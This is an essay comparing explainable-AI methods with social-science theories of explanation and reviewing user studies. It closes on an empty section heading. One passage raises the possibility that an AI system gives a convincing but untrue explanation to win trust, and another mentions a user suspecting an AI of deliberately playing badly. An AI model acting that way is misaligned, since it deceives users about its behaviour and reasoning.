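# Social-science theories of explanation as a critique of explainable AI

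## What explainable AI produced and what social scientists study

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field of research that develops methods to give people reasons for, or insight into, an AI system's outputs. A bank's model may accurately predict that a customer will default on a mortgage, but neither the customer nor the bank's staff can tell why it made that prediction. Researchers call such a model a black box.

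Work on the problem goes back to the expert systems of the 1970s, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. Interest faded and then returned with machine learning, in which models learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (Islam, Eberle and colleagues, 2021) dates the start of the current generation of tools to around 2015. The US defence research agency DARPA opened a funding programme under the XAI name in 2016.

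The hope behind the revival of explainable AI was that people who understand a system's decisions will come to trust it. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Tim Miller, a computer scientist then at the University of Melbourne, objected that most researchers in the field relied on their own intuitions about what a good explanation is. He and colleagues had first made this criticism in 2017, based on a small sample of papers. His remedy was to read what philosophers and psychologists had found about how people explain things to each other.

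### A typical explanation around 2017

Many of the explanations that explainable AI produced were short lists of weighted inputs. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced a method called LIME with the example of a model that predicts flu. A doctor sees that sneezing and headache counted towards flu and that the absence of fatigue counted against it. To produce the list, LIME makes thousands of altered copies of the case, each with some of the symptoms (or words, or patches of an image) removed, and runs every copy through the model. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, in which copies closer to the original case count more. The sum is limited to a few terms, at most ten in the published experiments. Its weights are the explanation, and they describe the model only near that one case. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that if the model behaves very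 irregularly even there, no faithful list of this kind may exist.

An input variable is a feature, and an explanation that gives each feature a number for its contribution to one output is a feature attribution. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that LIME and five other methods all had this form, and asked which numbers were the right ones. They took their answer, SHAP, from game theory. The Shapley value is a way to divide a team's winnings: each player gets the amount that he or she adds on joining, averaged over every order in which the team could have assembled. In SHAP the features are the players. The method starts from a base value, the model's average output when it has no information about the case, and divides the distance from there to the actual output:

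output = base value + contribution of feature 1 + contribution of feature 2 + …

Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of assigning contributions to features makes them add up correctly, gives absent features zero, and never lowers a feature's contribution when the model changes to rely on it more.

In one of their test cases, a model gives a patient a sickness score of 5 for fever alone or cough alone, 2 for both together, and 0 for neither. For a patient with both, the contributions, using the score of 0 as the base value, are as follows.

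| Order in which the features enter | Fever | Cough | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever first, then cough | +5 | −3 | 2 |
| Cough first, then fever | −3 | +5 | 2 |
| SHAP value (average of the two) | +1 | +1 | 2 |

The user sees only the bottom row, which adds up correctly but doesn't show that curing the cough would raise the score from 2 to 5. Lundberg and Lee checked their numbers against people's judgement. They described the model to 30 workers on an online marketplace for small paid tasks and asked them to divide the credit for the score. The most common answer matched SHAP much more closely than it matched rival methods. But because the workers could answer only by dividing credit, the test could show which division people prefer, but not whether people who want to know why a patient scored 2 want a division of credit at all.

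For images, explainable AI usually produced a saliency map. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) measured how steeply a network's score for a class such as "dog" changes when each pixel changes slightly, and drew the most influential pixels brightest. This takes one backward pass through the network. The bright area tends to fall on the object, consistently enough that Simonyan and colleagues used the maps to enter a 2013 contest for locating objects, though their network had learned only from labels for whole images.

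Displays like these can help people spot a model's flaws. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students. Ten trusted it, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw which patches of each image drove the predictions, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. All of them had taken a graduate course in machine learning, so the result is evidence about people who already know what a spurious correlation is, and much weaker evidence about patients or mortgage applicants.

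The methods are still in use. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) starts from the same sum, in which the features' contributions add up to the difference between each prediction and the average prediction.

### Interpretability, explanation and causal attribution

The field's vocabulary has never settled. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that papers claimed interpretability for their models without defining it. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, still found no standard way to define or evaluate explainability. Many writers have adopted Lipton's division between work on transparency ("how does the model work?") and work on explanations after the fact ("what else can the model tell me?").

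Here, a model is interpretable to the extent that a person can follow it. Islam and colleagues give a rule that predicts mortgage default if the customer's credit score is 748 or lower and the customer is behind on payments. Customers can read this rule and work out the reason for a prediction, so nobody has to explain the model to them. Interpretability depends on a model's size as well as its type, and Lipton pointed out that a very deep decision tree may be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

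An explanation, by contrast, has an explainer, who gives it, and an explainee, who receives it. In XAI the explainer is usually a program. In a chapter for general readers, Miller (2019) described the difference as whether people construct their own account of a decision or a program gives them one. LIME and SHAP take the second approach, because they leave the black box as it is and produce an explanation to go with it.

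Causal attribution means working out what caused an event. Miller argues that a program which extracts and displays the causes of a decision has done causal attribution but has not necessarily explained anything, since most lay users cannot make much of a causal chain, however it is presented. He follows the social psychologist Denis Hilton, who observed that the verb "to explain" takes three parts: someone explains something to someone. Causal attribution can be done without an audience, but explaining requires a person with a particular question and a gap in their knowledge, whereas a list of weights is the same for every reader.

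Miller adds that attribution is in many cases the easier part of the problem, because the underlying model already contains the causes. This is fair for a program that plans by explicit rules, but less so for a neural network, where it is hard to find out what produced an output. That difficulty is why much of the effort behind LIME and SHAP went into attribution.

### Three traditions of research on explanation

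Philosophers have worked the longest on what an explanation is. Aristotle distinguished four kinds of answer to a why-question, and all four can explain why a pen contains ink: it is made of something that does not leak, it is a pen and pens contain ink, somebody filled it, and pens are for writing. In the twentieth century Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim modelled explanation as logical deduction, but according to Miller, few now accept this account for everyday explanation. David Lewis's looser account was that to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history. Since the causal history of almost any event runs back without limit, his account leaves open which part an explainer should mention.

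Social psychologists have studied how people explain the behaviour of others for more than fifty years. Fritz Heider is the founding figure of this field. In 1944 he and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of two triangles and a circle moving around a screen. When asked to describe it, the viewers talked about what the shapes wanted and felt. Research in this tradition studies the causes that people perceive, which may not be the real ones, and Miller sums up its subject as "how we think we think". It is relevant to XAI because people who attribute intentions to moving shapes may well attribute them to robots too.

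Over the past two decades or so, cognitive psychologists have studied how people arrive at explanations of any kind and how they judge the ones they receive. Bob Rehder's experiments on categories, for example, found that people are readier to call a flightless animal a bird if it nests on the ground than if it nests in trees. The tree-nesting animal shares more features with a typical bird, but a flightless animal would have trouble building a nest in a tree. People consider how features are causally related, which a separate number for each feature does not convey.

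### Miller's review

For a 2019 review in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from these traditions and discussed a smaller number that he judged current and relevant. He drew four main findings, which he believed most AI researchers did not know. First, explanations are contrastive, meaning that people who ask why something happened want to know why it happened instead of something else. Second, explanations are selected. People almost never expect the complete cause of an event, and they settle, with some bias, on one or two causes out of very many. Third, explanations are social. The explainer transfers knowledge through a conversation or other interaction and fits it to what he or she thinks the other person believes. Fourth, citing causes works better than citing probabilities, and a statistical generalisation leaves people unsatisfied unless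 the explainer also gives a cause for the generalisation.

Miller limited these claims to everyday explanation, by which he meant explanations of why a particular event, property or decision came about. His review covers scientific explanation, which deals with general relationships, only where it helps with the everyday kind. He justified the limit by citing earlier AI research in which users lost trust when they could not understand specific decisions they had observed. LIME and SHAP fall within this limit because both explain one output at a time. Other XAI tools fall outside it, such as the partial dependence plot, which shows how a model's predictions change on average, over all customers, as the credit score rises. An auditor might want that kind of overview, but the four findings do not directly cover it. The findings also come largely from studies of people explaining things to people.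 It is reasonable to conjecture that they apply to explanations from machines, but the review does not test this.

To illustrate his points Miller imagined a program that sorts images of arthropods, the group of animals that includes insects and spiders, for entomologists. It has learned from a large and valid set of data, it is highly accurate, and it can answer questions about its decisions. Miller supplied a simple lay model of the differences between four types (compound eyes are eyes made up of many small units):

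| Type | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

A user asks why the program labelled image J as a spider instead of a beetle. The program answers that the animal has eight legs, as spiders do, while beetles have six. When the user asks how it got eight, the program highlights the legs it counted on the image. Asked how it knows that spiders have eight legs, it replies that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training data were labelled "spider". The user objects that an octopus can have eight legs too, and the program says that its only function is to classify arthropods.

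A feature attribution for image J would assign a number to each of the table's five columns. The program's first answer mentions only one. Spiders and beetles differ in four of the five, so even with the beetle named as the alternative, the program had to choose which differences to mention. It left out the eyes and the wings, and the user did not miss them. Each later answer responds to what the user has just asked. The reply about the training data is statistical, and it seems perfectly acceptable, probably because the user asked how the program had learned its rule, and the frequency of the label in the data caused that rule.

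Miller called the dialogue idealised and did not build the program. He noted that the program would have to record what it had already told the user and might have to infer what the user had concluded from it. Paterakis and colleagues have since proposed using an agent built on a large language model to conduct the conversation. The agent would run tools such as SHAP in the background and describe the results in terms suited to the user's expertise.

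## The charge that researchers built explanations for themselves

Miller's evidence that AI researchers did not know the social-science findings was a short workshop paper he wrote with two colleagues. In *Explainable AI*, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) claimed that most researchers in the field, including the three of them, were building explanations to suit themselves rather than the people who would have to use them.

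### An argument from software design

The paper's subtitle is a warning about inmates running the asylum, a phrase from Alan Cooper, a software designer known as the father of the programming language Visual Basic. He complained that programmers, rather than interaction designers, decide how software behaves and end up designing it for people like themselves. In *The Inmates Are Running the Asylum*, Cooper (2004) jokingly classed programmers as a separate species, *Homo logicus*, and described four ways he had seen them think and behave differently from everyone else. For a 1999 keynote of the same title, he compared the situation more gently to building contractors telling the architects where to put the windows.

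Applied to explainable AI, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People who design for others without studying them will design for people like themselves.
2. In explainable AI, the people who decide what counts as a good explanation are the experts who understand the models best.
3. These experts are badly placed to judge what helps a lay user, because they already have the knowledge that the user lacks. Their intuition will mislead them.
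4. Philosophers, psychologists and cognitive scientists have studied what people look for in an explanation, and experiments can show whether a given explanation helps.
5. Therefore researchers should build on that work and test their explanations with people. If they rely on intuition instead, many of their explanations will fail the intended users.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which Miller and colleagues did not test. Cooper based his claims about programmers on his own observations.

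Some more direct evidence has since come from a survey that Zofia Frackowiak ran for a master's thesis, reported in Stefanowski (2026), *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*. Her 148 participants looked at photographs of well-known animals, along with versions in which three methods had highlighted what an image classifier relied on. They picked up to two versions they thought best, without knowing which method had produced each. Participants who had used XAI methods before tended to prefer ProtoPNet, which works with typical examples of each class, while the others preferred ACE, which searches the data for recurring concepts. A researcher who relied on personal taste would probably have chosen the wrong method for a lay audience. But this is a single survey of preferences, and people can like an explanation without understanding the model any better.

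### The 2017 count

To find out whether researchers were neglecting the social sciences, Miller and colleagues went through a reading list on the workshop's website. The organisers had asked people to send in related papers, and by 16 May 2017 the list had 23. Miller and colleagues had not contributed to it, so they could not have picked papers to suit their argument. They excluded one, a survey by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, because it summarised the research they wanted AI researchers to read. They judged 17 of the other 22 to be about explainable AI and five off topic.

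Each paper received a "data driven" score from 0 to 2 and a "validation" score of 0 or 1. Its data driven score was 1 if it cited at least one work that met three conditions: the work was mainly about how humans explain things or attribute causes, it backed its claims with behavioural experiments, and it either appeared outside computer science or contributed to the understanding of explanation in general. The score was 2 if the paper also described an algorithm for generating explanations that its authors had derived from such research. The validation score was 1 if the paper's own evaluation used data from behavioural studies.

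| Criterion | Papers | Not scored | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data driven | 17 on topic | 1 | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| Data driven | 5 off topic | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Validation | 17 on topic | 3 | 10 | 4 | n/a |
| Validation | 5 off topic | 0 | 4 | 1 | n/a |

The on-topic paper without a "data driven" score cited a work that Miller and colleagues could not find. The three papers without a validation score were reviews or position papers, which had nothing to test.

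Miller and colleagues write that four on-topic papers cited relevant social science, but their table shows five. The fifth, which scored 2, is a survey of explanation in case-based reasoning (programs that solve a new problem by recalling similar old ones). That is an odd score for a survey, because it requires an algorithm. It is therefore doubtful that any on-topic paper on the list had turned social-science findings into a new way of generating explanations, which supports this part of the charge.

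The evidence supports the part about testing less well. Miller and colleagues wrote that serious behavioural experiments were not going on, but four of the 14 on-topic papers with something to test had tested it with people. These were the LIME paper, a 2016 paper by Hendricks and colleagues on generating visual explanations, a 2015 paper by Kulesza and colleagues on explanatory debugging, and a 2004 paper by van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso on explaining small-unit military tactics.

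The paper-by-paper scores in an appendix show a pattern that Miller and colleagues did not discuss. Four papers had reported tests with people and five had cited qualifying social science, but none had done both (though two of the five were a review and a position paper). So nine of the 17 had done one or the other, if only by citing a single study. Six of the papers with something to test had clearly done neither.

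Miller and colleagues called their survey a light scan, meant only as an illustration, and acknowledged that some authors on the list might not consider their work to be explainable AI. They believed the pattern held more generally because it matched other papers they had read. The list included work from as far back as 1991, so it was not a snapshot of the field in 2017. Counting citations and experiments can also show only how researchers work, and finding out whether their explanations fail lay users requires testing them on lay users.

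### How many papers report a test with people

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), Suh, Hurley and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory repeated the validation half of the count with far more papers. Working with a professional librarian, they searched Scopus, a large database of academic publications, and found 18,254 papers and preprints on explainable AI. A narrower search for terms that suggest human evaluation left 253. Three people scored each one. They set aside 16 as off topic, found no human evaluation in 109, and found some form of human study in 128, which is 0.7% of the 18,254.

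The true share must be higher, and probably much higher. The narrower search covered only titles and abstracts, and looked for "human", "user" or "end-user" shortly before one of a few words, such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". The word "study" was not among them. Suh and colleagues therefore counted a paper as untested if its abstract mentioned a user study with 40 participants but used none of the listed phrases, or if it described its experiment only in the main text. They did not read the roughly 18,000 papers that the search left out.

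Suh and colleagues anticipated the worry and replied that even if their search had undercounted by a factor of ten, the share would rise only to 7%. For papers that introduce new methods, that allowance is too small. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, read the main text of 312 such papers from twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. They found a user study in 22%, about thirty times the share that Suh and colleagues reported. Some of the gap arises because Suh and colleagues' 18,254 papers include work that uses explanations to make scientific discoveries, where they concede that tests of human understanding are probably unnecessary.

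One in five papers with a user study is still not many, and that share hardly changed from 2016 to 2020, while the share with quantitative tests of any kind rose slightly. Only 23% of the user studies, or about one paper in twenty overall, involved experts in the field where the system would be used. A third of the 312 papers offered only examples that looked convincing.

In the newest count, *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to answer yes-or-no questions about 617 recent papers from the three main machine-learning conferences. The model classified 77% as proposing a new method and 11% as reporting a user study. The share with a user study was 19% to 20% in smaller samples from two 2025 conferences, one on computer vision and one on language processing. The 11% is approximate, because the model's answers matched the researchers' own in only 88% of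 the 25 cases they checked. It also may not mean that testing has declined since 2020, because many of the 617 papers study the internal workings of neural networks, often to understand the networks rather than to serve a user.

| Count | Papers | How the count was made | Share with a test on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | 14 on-topic papers from a reading list | Authors scored each paper | 29% |
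| Nauta and colleagues | 312 that introduced a method | Authors read the main text | 22% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 in a database | Keyword search, then authors scored 253 | 0.7% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 from machine-learning conferences | Language model answered set questions | 11% |

Suh and colleagues give a different figure from the 29% in the first row. They mistakenly write that none of the 23 papers in the 2017 count included any empirical testing and that all 23 appeared at the workshop. The papers came from a reading list, and according to the original table, four on-topic papers and one off-topic paper included tests with people. The numbers are too small to establish a trend, but they do not support the claim that the field began with no such tests.

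All four counts include tests of any quality, and many of the tests are weak. Of the 128 papers in which Suh and colleagues found a human study, 13 did not give the number of participants. Many relied on college students, and some on two or three experts. Many asked participants little more than whether the explanation seemed explainable, but Shymanski, Brue and Sen found in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) that most explanations raise satisfaction whatever their quality.

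Testing a finished explanation on users is also different from designing it for them, as Cooper wanted. Nguyen, Canossa and Zhu (2024), in *How Human-Centered Explainable AI Interface Are Designed and Evaluated*, examined 53 XAI publications that had involved people in some way. In 45 of them, people took part in the evaluation. In only 15 had the researchers studied users and their needs beforehand, and only nine had done both. So even among the minority of researchers who involve people, most start from their own idea of what an explanation should be.

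### Developers and auditors as users

Other researchers have repeated the charge. In *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021), Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, who specialize in how people work with machines, complained that a typical project starts with an assertion, such as "an explanation should be simple", and ends with an algorithm that implements it, without evidence that the assertion was right or that the result works. They also argued that the field had ignored four decades of its own history, since researchers on expert systems had studied users from the 1970s on. Paterakis and colleagues call the problem "expert-centric bias", and Stefanowski writes that current methods give too much weight to the developer's point of view. These criticisms are mostly restatements, and Paterakis and colleagues, for instance, cite the 2017 paper as their authority.

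An obvious reply to all of them is that developers are users too. An engineer who builds a tool to find faults in a model, for herself and for other engineers, is right to design it for people like herself. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, distinguish four audiences:

- developers, who want to debug and improve the model;
- operators, such as doctors and bankers, who use its outputs to make decisions;
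- validators, such as auditors, who check it for fairness and compliance with the law;
- subjects, such as patients and customers, who have to live with the decision and may want to contest it.

Developers know a great deal about the technology but often little about medicine or banking, and for operators it is the other way round. An explanation that is too detailed for a patient may be too coarse for a developer, so it makes little sense to fault a method for being hard for lay people to follow unless somebody offered it to them.

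The reply is sound, but it answers the charge for less of the field than it might seem to. Dhar and colleagues also matched methods to audiences, and judged that LIME, SHAP and gradient-based feature attributions suit developers and auditors best. Of the six groups of methods they considered, they recommended only counterfactual explanations for people affected by a decision. This is close to what Miller and colleagues had said, but Dhar and colleagues treat it as a fact about the tools rather than a fault in the researchers.

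European law on explanation mostly concerns the audiences that these tools suit least. CERRE's *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), a report from a think tank on regulation, reviewed the European Union's rules and court decisions that bear on explanation. It identified much the same four audiences, but most of the legal objectives concerned either people who oversee a system or people affected by its decisions. According to the report, most research had focused on the needs of data scientists.

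Researchers often have more than one audience in mind. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 people who had worked with XAI methods, most of them academics, about a recent project. Respondents could name several intended audiences, and 62% named machine-learning researchers and practitioners, 50% named experts in other fields, and 29% named non-experts. Only 12% had run a user study to check whether the explanations were correct, and 44% reported difficulty understanding the results or explaining them to end users. The sample is small, and people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer. Still, the survey suggests that problems start when people who can interpret a tool hand it to people who cannot.

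One way around the problem, without changing the tools, is to have a trained data analyst explain the results to non-experts, as Paterakis and colleagues propose. This might work in a hospital or a bank, but it would take up an analyst's time, and the program itself would still not have explained anything to the final user.

### Alternatives to intuition

LIME scored 0 for "data driven", the measure of its use of social science, yet Ribeiro and colleagues had run a series of experiments with people. Miller and colleagues called the work remarkable and accepted that the team had built up its own understanding of how people evaluate explanations. They replied that many researchers will not be able to do the same, and that the published research is a sound place for them to start. This is sensible advice, but a 0 for "data driven" is not in itself a sign that a researcher relied on intuition.

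Citing social science does not reliably lead to testing either. Of the 253 papers that Suh and colleagues examined, only 11 cited the 2017 paper. Six of the 11 included tests of their explanations with people, about the same proportion as among the rest. Eleven papers are too few to be conclusive, but they give no sign that researchers who cite the argument are more likely to test their explanations. Miller and colleagues also warned that some XAI papers still drew on outdated theories, namely Hempel and Oppenheim's deductive model and Harold Kelley's covariation model of how people attribute causes.

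Another defence is that early work does not need human participants. Researchers can instead use proxy tests, in which a computer measures a property of the explanation, such as its length or how much the model's output changes when they delete the features the explanation ranks highest. Miller and colleagues agreed that proxy tests are valid, especially in early development, and did not ask for a behavioural experiment in every paper. Nauta and colleagues collected further arguments for this defence. A premature user study can lead researchers to drop a good idea or promote a poor one. Small changes to a method's settings can produce thousands of different explanations, far more than anyone could test on people. Results from user studies are rarely replicable, and participants tend to favour simple explanations that match their expectations.

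These are good reasons to put off a user study. But Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, whose classification of such tests many researchers use, held that proxies work best once user studies have confirmed that people can interpret that type of model. If researchers were using proxies as a first stage, the share of papers with user studies should have risen as the methods matured, but up to 2020 it did not. This trend could mislead, because the count by Nauta and colleagues covers the papers that introduced each method, and other researchers may have tested the same methods later. Moshkovitz and colleagues also note that user studies are more common at conferences on human-computer interaction, which neither count included.

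A broader objection is that useful inventions often come before the theory that explains them. Engineers built deep learning systems that worked long before anyone could say why, and explainable AI might develop the same way, with many improvised methods first and agreement on what makes a good explanation later. Moshkovitz and colleagues think this is unlikely. In deep learning, engineers could measure improvements in predictive performance, so they could tell which inventions to keep. Explainable AI has no comparable measure of progress, and in their view more improvised methods will probably add to the confusion.

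## Why people ask for explanations, and when AI users want them

User studies normally give people an explanation and measure whether it helped them, but not whether they would have asked for one. In an example from Lombrozo and Liquin's *Explanation Is Effective Because It Is Selective* (2023), someone who notices a soggy pie crust may wonder why it is soggy, but not why the clock reads 1:37 p.m. If AI users are as selective, a program that explains every output will mostly give explanations they didn't want.

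### What people use explanations for

Heider thought people look for explanations so they can form a stable picture of a person or thing and use it to predict and control what happens next. For instance, a driver who learns that her car brakes for shadows can expect it to brake under the next bridge.

Lombrozo puts more weight on learning general patterns. In a paper with the psychologist Emily Liquin, she gives the example of asking why some people are allergic to cats. The answer will probably reveal facts about the immune system that apply well beyond cats. Students who explain worked problems to themselves often do better on new ones. According to Miller, even people who explain something incorrectly can end up understanding it better.

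The social psychologist Bertram Malle gives two reasons why people ask for explanations. They want to find meaning, which he sees as reconciling things they know that seem to contradict each other. They also want to manage their relations with others, by reaching a shared understanding or changing what someone believes, feels or does.

When an explanation serves a social purpose, the explainer and the explainee may want different things from it. Miller writes that if an AI system's explanation is meant to win a user's trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes work better than the true cause. But that explanation would give a user who wanted to predict the system a worse idea of how it behaves.

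### Surprise and expected benefit

Surprise is the usual answer to what makes people ask why. Miller cites research showing that people tend to ask about events they find abnormal or unexpected. This fits Heider's view, since a failed prediction is a sign that a person's understanding of the world needs correcting. Knowing what the person expected also helps the explainer, because the expected outcome is often the foil, the alternative they want the actual outcome compared with.

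The economist George Loewenstein proposed a related account, in which people become curious when they notice a gap between what they know and what they want to know. A modest gap makes them most curious, because they expect to learn something new and closing the gap seems worth trying.

Liquin and Lombrozo tested these ideas on questions that people had really asked. For *Determinants and Consequences of the Need for Explanation* (2018), they took 30 why-questions from a Reddit forum where users request simple explanations, such as why most pencils are yellow. Each of 72 adults rated eight questions on how strongly they demanded an explanation, and later chose three to see answered. Each extra point on the seven-point scale raised the odds of choosing a question by about a fifth. (The paper's text says 120%, but its own coefficient gives odds 1.2 times as high.)

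In *A functional approach to explanation-seeking curiosity* (2020), Liquin and Lombrozo reported a larger set of studies, with 867 adults, on what influences such ratings. In the first study, 195 people each rated eight questions for curiosity and for 13 possible triggers of it. Some triggers concerned how a fact fits what the person already believes, such as whether it is surprising or new, while others concerned whether the answer would teach the person something or be useful later.

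The backward-looking ratings accounted for 21% of the variation in curiosity, and adding the forward-looking ones raised this to 51%. Surprise still predicted curiosity, but the three strongest predictors were all about benefit: expecting to learn something new, thinking that even people who already know the answer could learn from it, and expecting the answer to be useful.

Every question in the first study came from someone who had wanted an answer, so the results might not apply to questions that people never think to ask. For about half of the 187 participants in the second study, Liquin and Lombrozo therefore made questions, such as why dogs are a type of canine, from a database of common facts. Across both kinds of question, expected learning and expected usefulness in other situations each predicted curiosity almost twice as strongly as surprise and novelty did.

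Liquin and Lombrozo acknowledge that these studies show correlations between ratings and can't establish what causes curiosity. People who rate a question as interesting may then rate its answer as useful just to be consistent. The ratings were much worse at predicting which answers people chose to read, explaining only 9% of the variation even with the forward-looking ratings included. Expected benefit seems to matter more than surprise, but neither is a good predictor of what a particular person will ask.

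The studies also tested two accounts from philosophy and found little support for either. In one of them, Stephen Grimm proposed that an event needs explaining when people can easily imagine things going differently. How easily participants could imagine this did not predict their curiosity. This result is only weak evidence against Miller's claim that why-questions are contrastive, because people can have an alternative in mind even if its vividness doesn't make them more curious.

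According to the other account, by Wong and Yudell, people should seek an explanation when something does not fit their map of the world. In the first study, with the other ratings held constant, people were slightly less curious about claims that did not fit well with their beliefs. Perhaps people who doubt a claim see nothing to explain. If so, a user who thinks an AI system's output is wrong may dismiss it instead of asking for an explanation.

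### Which behaviour people wonder about

Malle and Joshua Knobe studied curiosity about behaviour, and Malle (1997) summarised their five studies in *People's Folk Theory of Behavior*. They assumed that people wonder why something happened only if they are aware of it, have no explanation for it, and think it matters that they don't have one. They then sorted behaviour by whether it is intentional and whether other people can observe it.

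| | Intentional | Unintentional |
|---|---|---|
| Observable | Actions (watering a plant) | Mere behaviours (tripping) |
| Unobservable | Intentional thoughts (planning a route) | Experiences (feeling anxious) |

Malle and Knobe predicted that people would wonder more about their own unintentional behaviour than their intentional behaviour, because people usually think they know why they did something on purpose. They predicted the opposite for other people's behaviour, because intentional acts reveal more about a person and have more social consequences. To test this, they coded three twentieth-century novels and students' records of their daily thoughts. They studied explanations using diaries, conversations and people's memories of explaining things.

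| | Share about intentional behaviour | Share about observable behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Wondering about one's own behaviour | 27% | 33% |
| Wondering about someone else's | 67% | 74% |
| Explaining one's own behaviour to oneself | 26% | 30% |
| Explaining someone else's to oneself | 65% | 74% |
| Explaining anyone's behaviour to another person | 62% | 70% |

When people explain their own behaviour to someone else, they switch to explaining the kind of behaviour that the listener would wonder about. The figures may partly reflect what people notice. In an unpublished study that Malle describes, students talked in pairs and then listed what had been going on. They listed more feelings and other unobservable events for themselves than for their partners.

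Users observe an AI system from outside. If the same pattern holds, they will ask mostly about visible acts that look deliberate, such as a chatbot's refusal or a self-driving car's lane change. This prediction depends on how far people see a program's acts as deliberate.

### How often AI users want an explanation

Beretta and Rinzivillo (2026), in *Not All Explanations Are Sought*, criticize research on explainable AI for assuming that users want explanations and will engage with them. A review of 58 studies of end users, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) from a user perspective* (Haque, Islam and Mikalef, 2022), illustrates their point. It sorts users' needs into format, completeness, accuracy and currency (whether the information is recent). These categories describe what an explanation should be like when a user wants one, but they don't show how often users do.

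Asking users which explanations they want is unreliable. *Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025) points out that people tend to say yes when offered a particular explanation because they see no downside. An open question avoids this problem but requires them to imagine what they might have wanted.

An early study, *Are explanations always important?* (Bunt, Lount and Lauzon, 2012), measured everyday demand more directly. For two weeks, 14 people kept a diary of their use of "low-cost" intelligent software, which helps with low-stakes decisions. They wanted an explanation in only 7% of their entries. In interviews with 21 people, the effort of looking at an explanation tended to outweigh the expected benefit. The samples are small and the software is long out of date, so the 7% is weak evidence about demand today. The finding that people weigh effort against benefit is more likely to hold today,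 since it fits what Liquin and Lombrozo found about curiosity.

People seem to want explanations more when more depends on the decision. According to a summary in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), Juneja and colleagues found that people value explanations for complex or critical tasks but don't need them when a task is simple or has one clear answer.

Even when a program displays an explanation automatically, people may barely look at it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) set out to compare how different explanation formats affect trust, and assumed that participants would read the explanations. Participants used a table of grades, family background and tuition debts to predict whether a university student would graduate or drop out. Each participant judged 15 students, and for each one made a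 first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. Most of the 283 participants also saw an explanation of how much each feature had counted, shown as highlighting, a bar chart or text.

In a study by Spillner and colleagues, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation in 44.8% of cases. In the later round, the researchers also tested attention by hiding an instruction in one explanation to choose the plainly wrong answer. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% missed the instruction.

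The participants weren't simply clicking through, although this looks like carelessness. They got 65.5% of cases right on their own and 72.3% after seeing the AI's suggestion, and those who decided fastest did no worse than the rest. The instruction was hidden in the easiest case, where the AI had agreed with everyone's first choice. Across all cases, participants took about half as long to make their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. So they seem to have paid more attention to explanations when they had a reason to doubt themselves or the AI. Still, 72.3% is about what they would have scored by accepting every suggestion, since the AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases.

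Paid volunteers in an online study have less reason to read carefully than a doctor with a patient, but interviews have produced similar results. Participants in *EUCA* (2021) felt less need to check explanations when a prediction matched what they expected, and one said that doing so would "waste my time". Most of those who still wanted an explanation had a use for it. One wanted reasons to give a client who might dispute the price of a house. Another, imagining a predicted 80% chance of diabetes, wanted to know which parts of the health record mattered most, in case something could be changed.

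Maria Riveiro and Serge Thill tested whether expectations determine which explanations people want. In *'That's (not) the output I expected!'* (2021), they showed 181 people the outputs of a program that sorts texts into classes, along with explanations. Some explanations were factual, giving the reasons for the class the program chose. Others, which Riveiro and Thill called counterfactual, gave the reasons for that class instead of another. They predicted that factual explanations would suit expected outputs and counterfactual explanations would suit unexpected ones. The results supported the first part of the prediction, but neither kind of explanation seemed right for unexpected outputs.

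A follow-up, *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems* (Riveiro and Thill, 2022), asked one group to choose the explanation they wanted from a list and another to describe it in their own words. A later talk, *Explanations, expectations and empirical studies* (Riveiro, 2024), reports that people often wanted no explanation when the output matched their expectations. When it did not, they most often asked how the system works, but their answers varied, so surprise is a better guide to when people want an explanation than to what it should contain.

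People also want explanations from a program that works alongside them. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026), participants solved problems with an AI that could make its own moves. When the researchers asked what they disliked about the AI and what it should do differently, five participants said it needed to explain itself. Neither question mentioned explanations, so these answers are better evidence of demand than if participants had accepted an offer of explanations. One participant wanted a commentary on the moves to "pick up where it left off". Another suspected the AI of choosing bad moves on purpose.

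The driving results that Riveiro reports are more about the effects of explanations than the demand for them. Drivers followed advice on economical driving more often when the system explained it. Explanations can evidently be useful to people who might not have asked for them.

### Explaining on request or after a surprise

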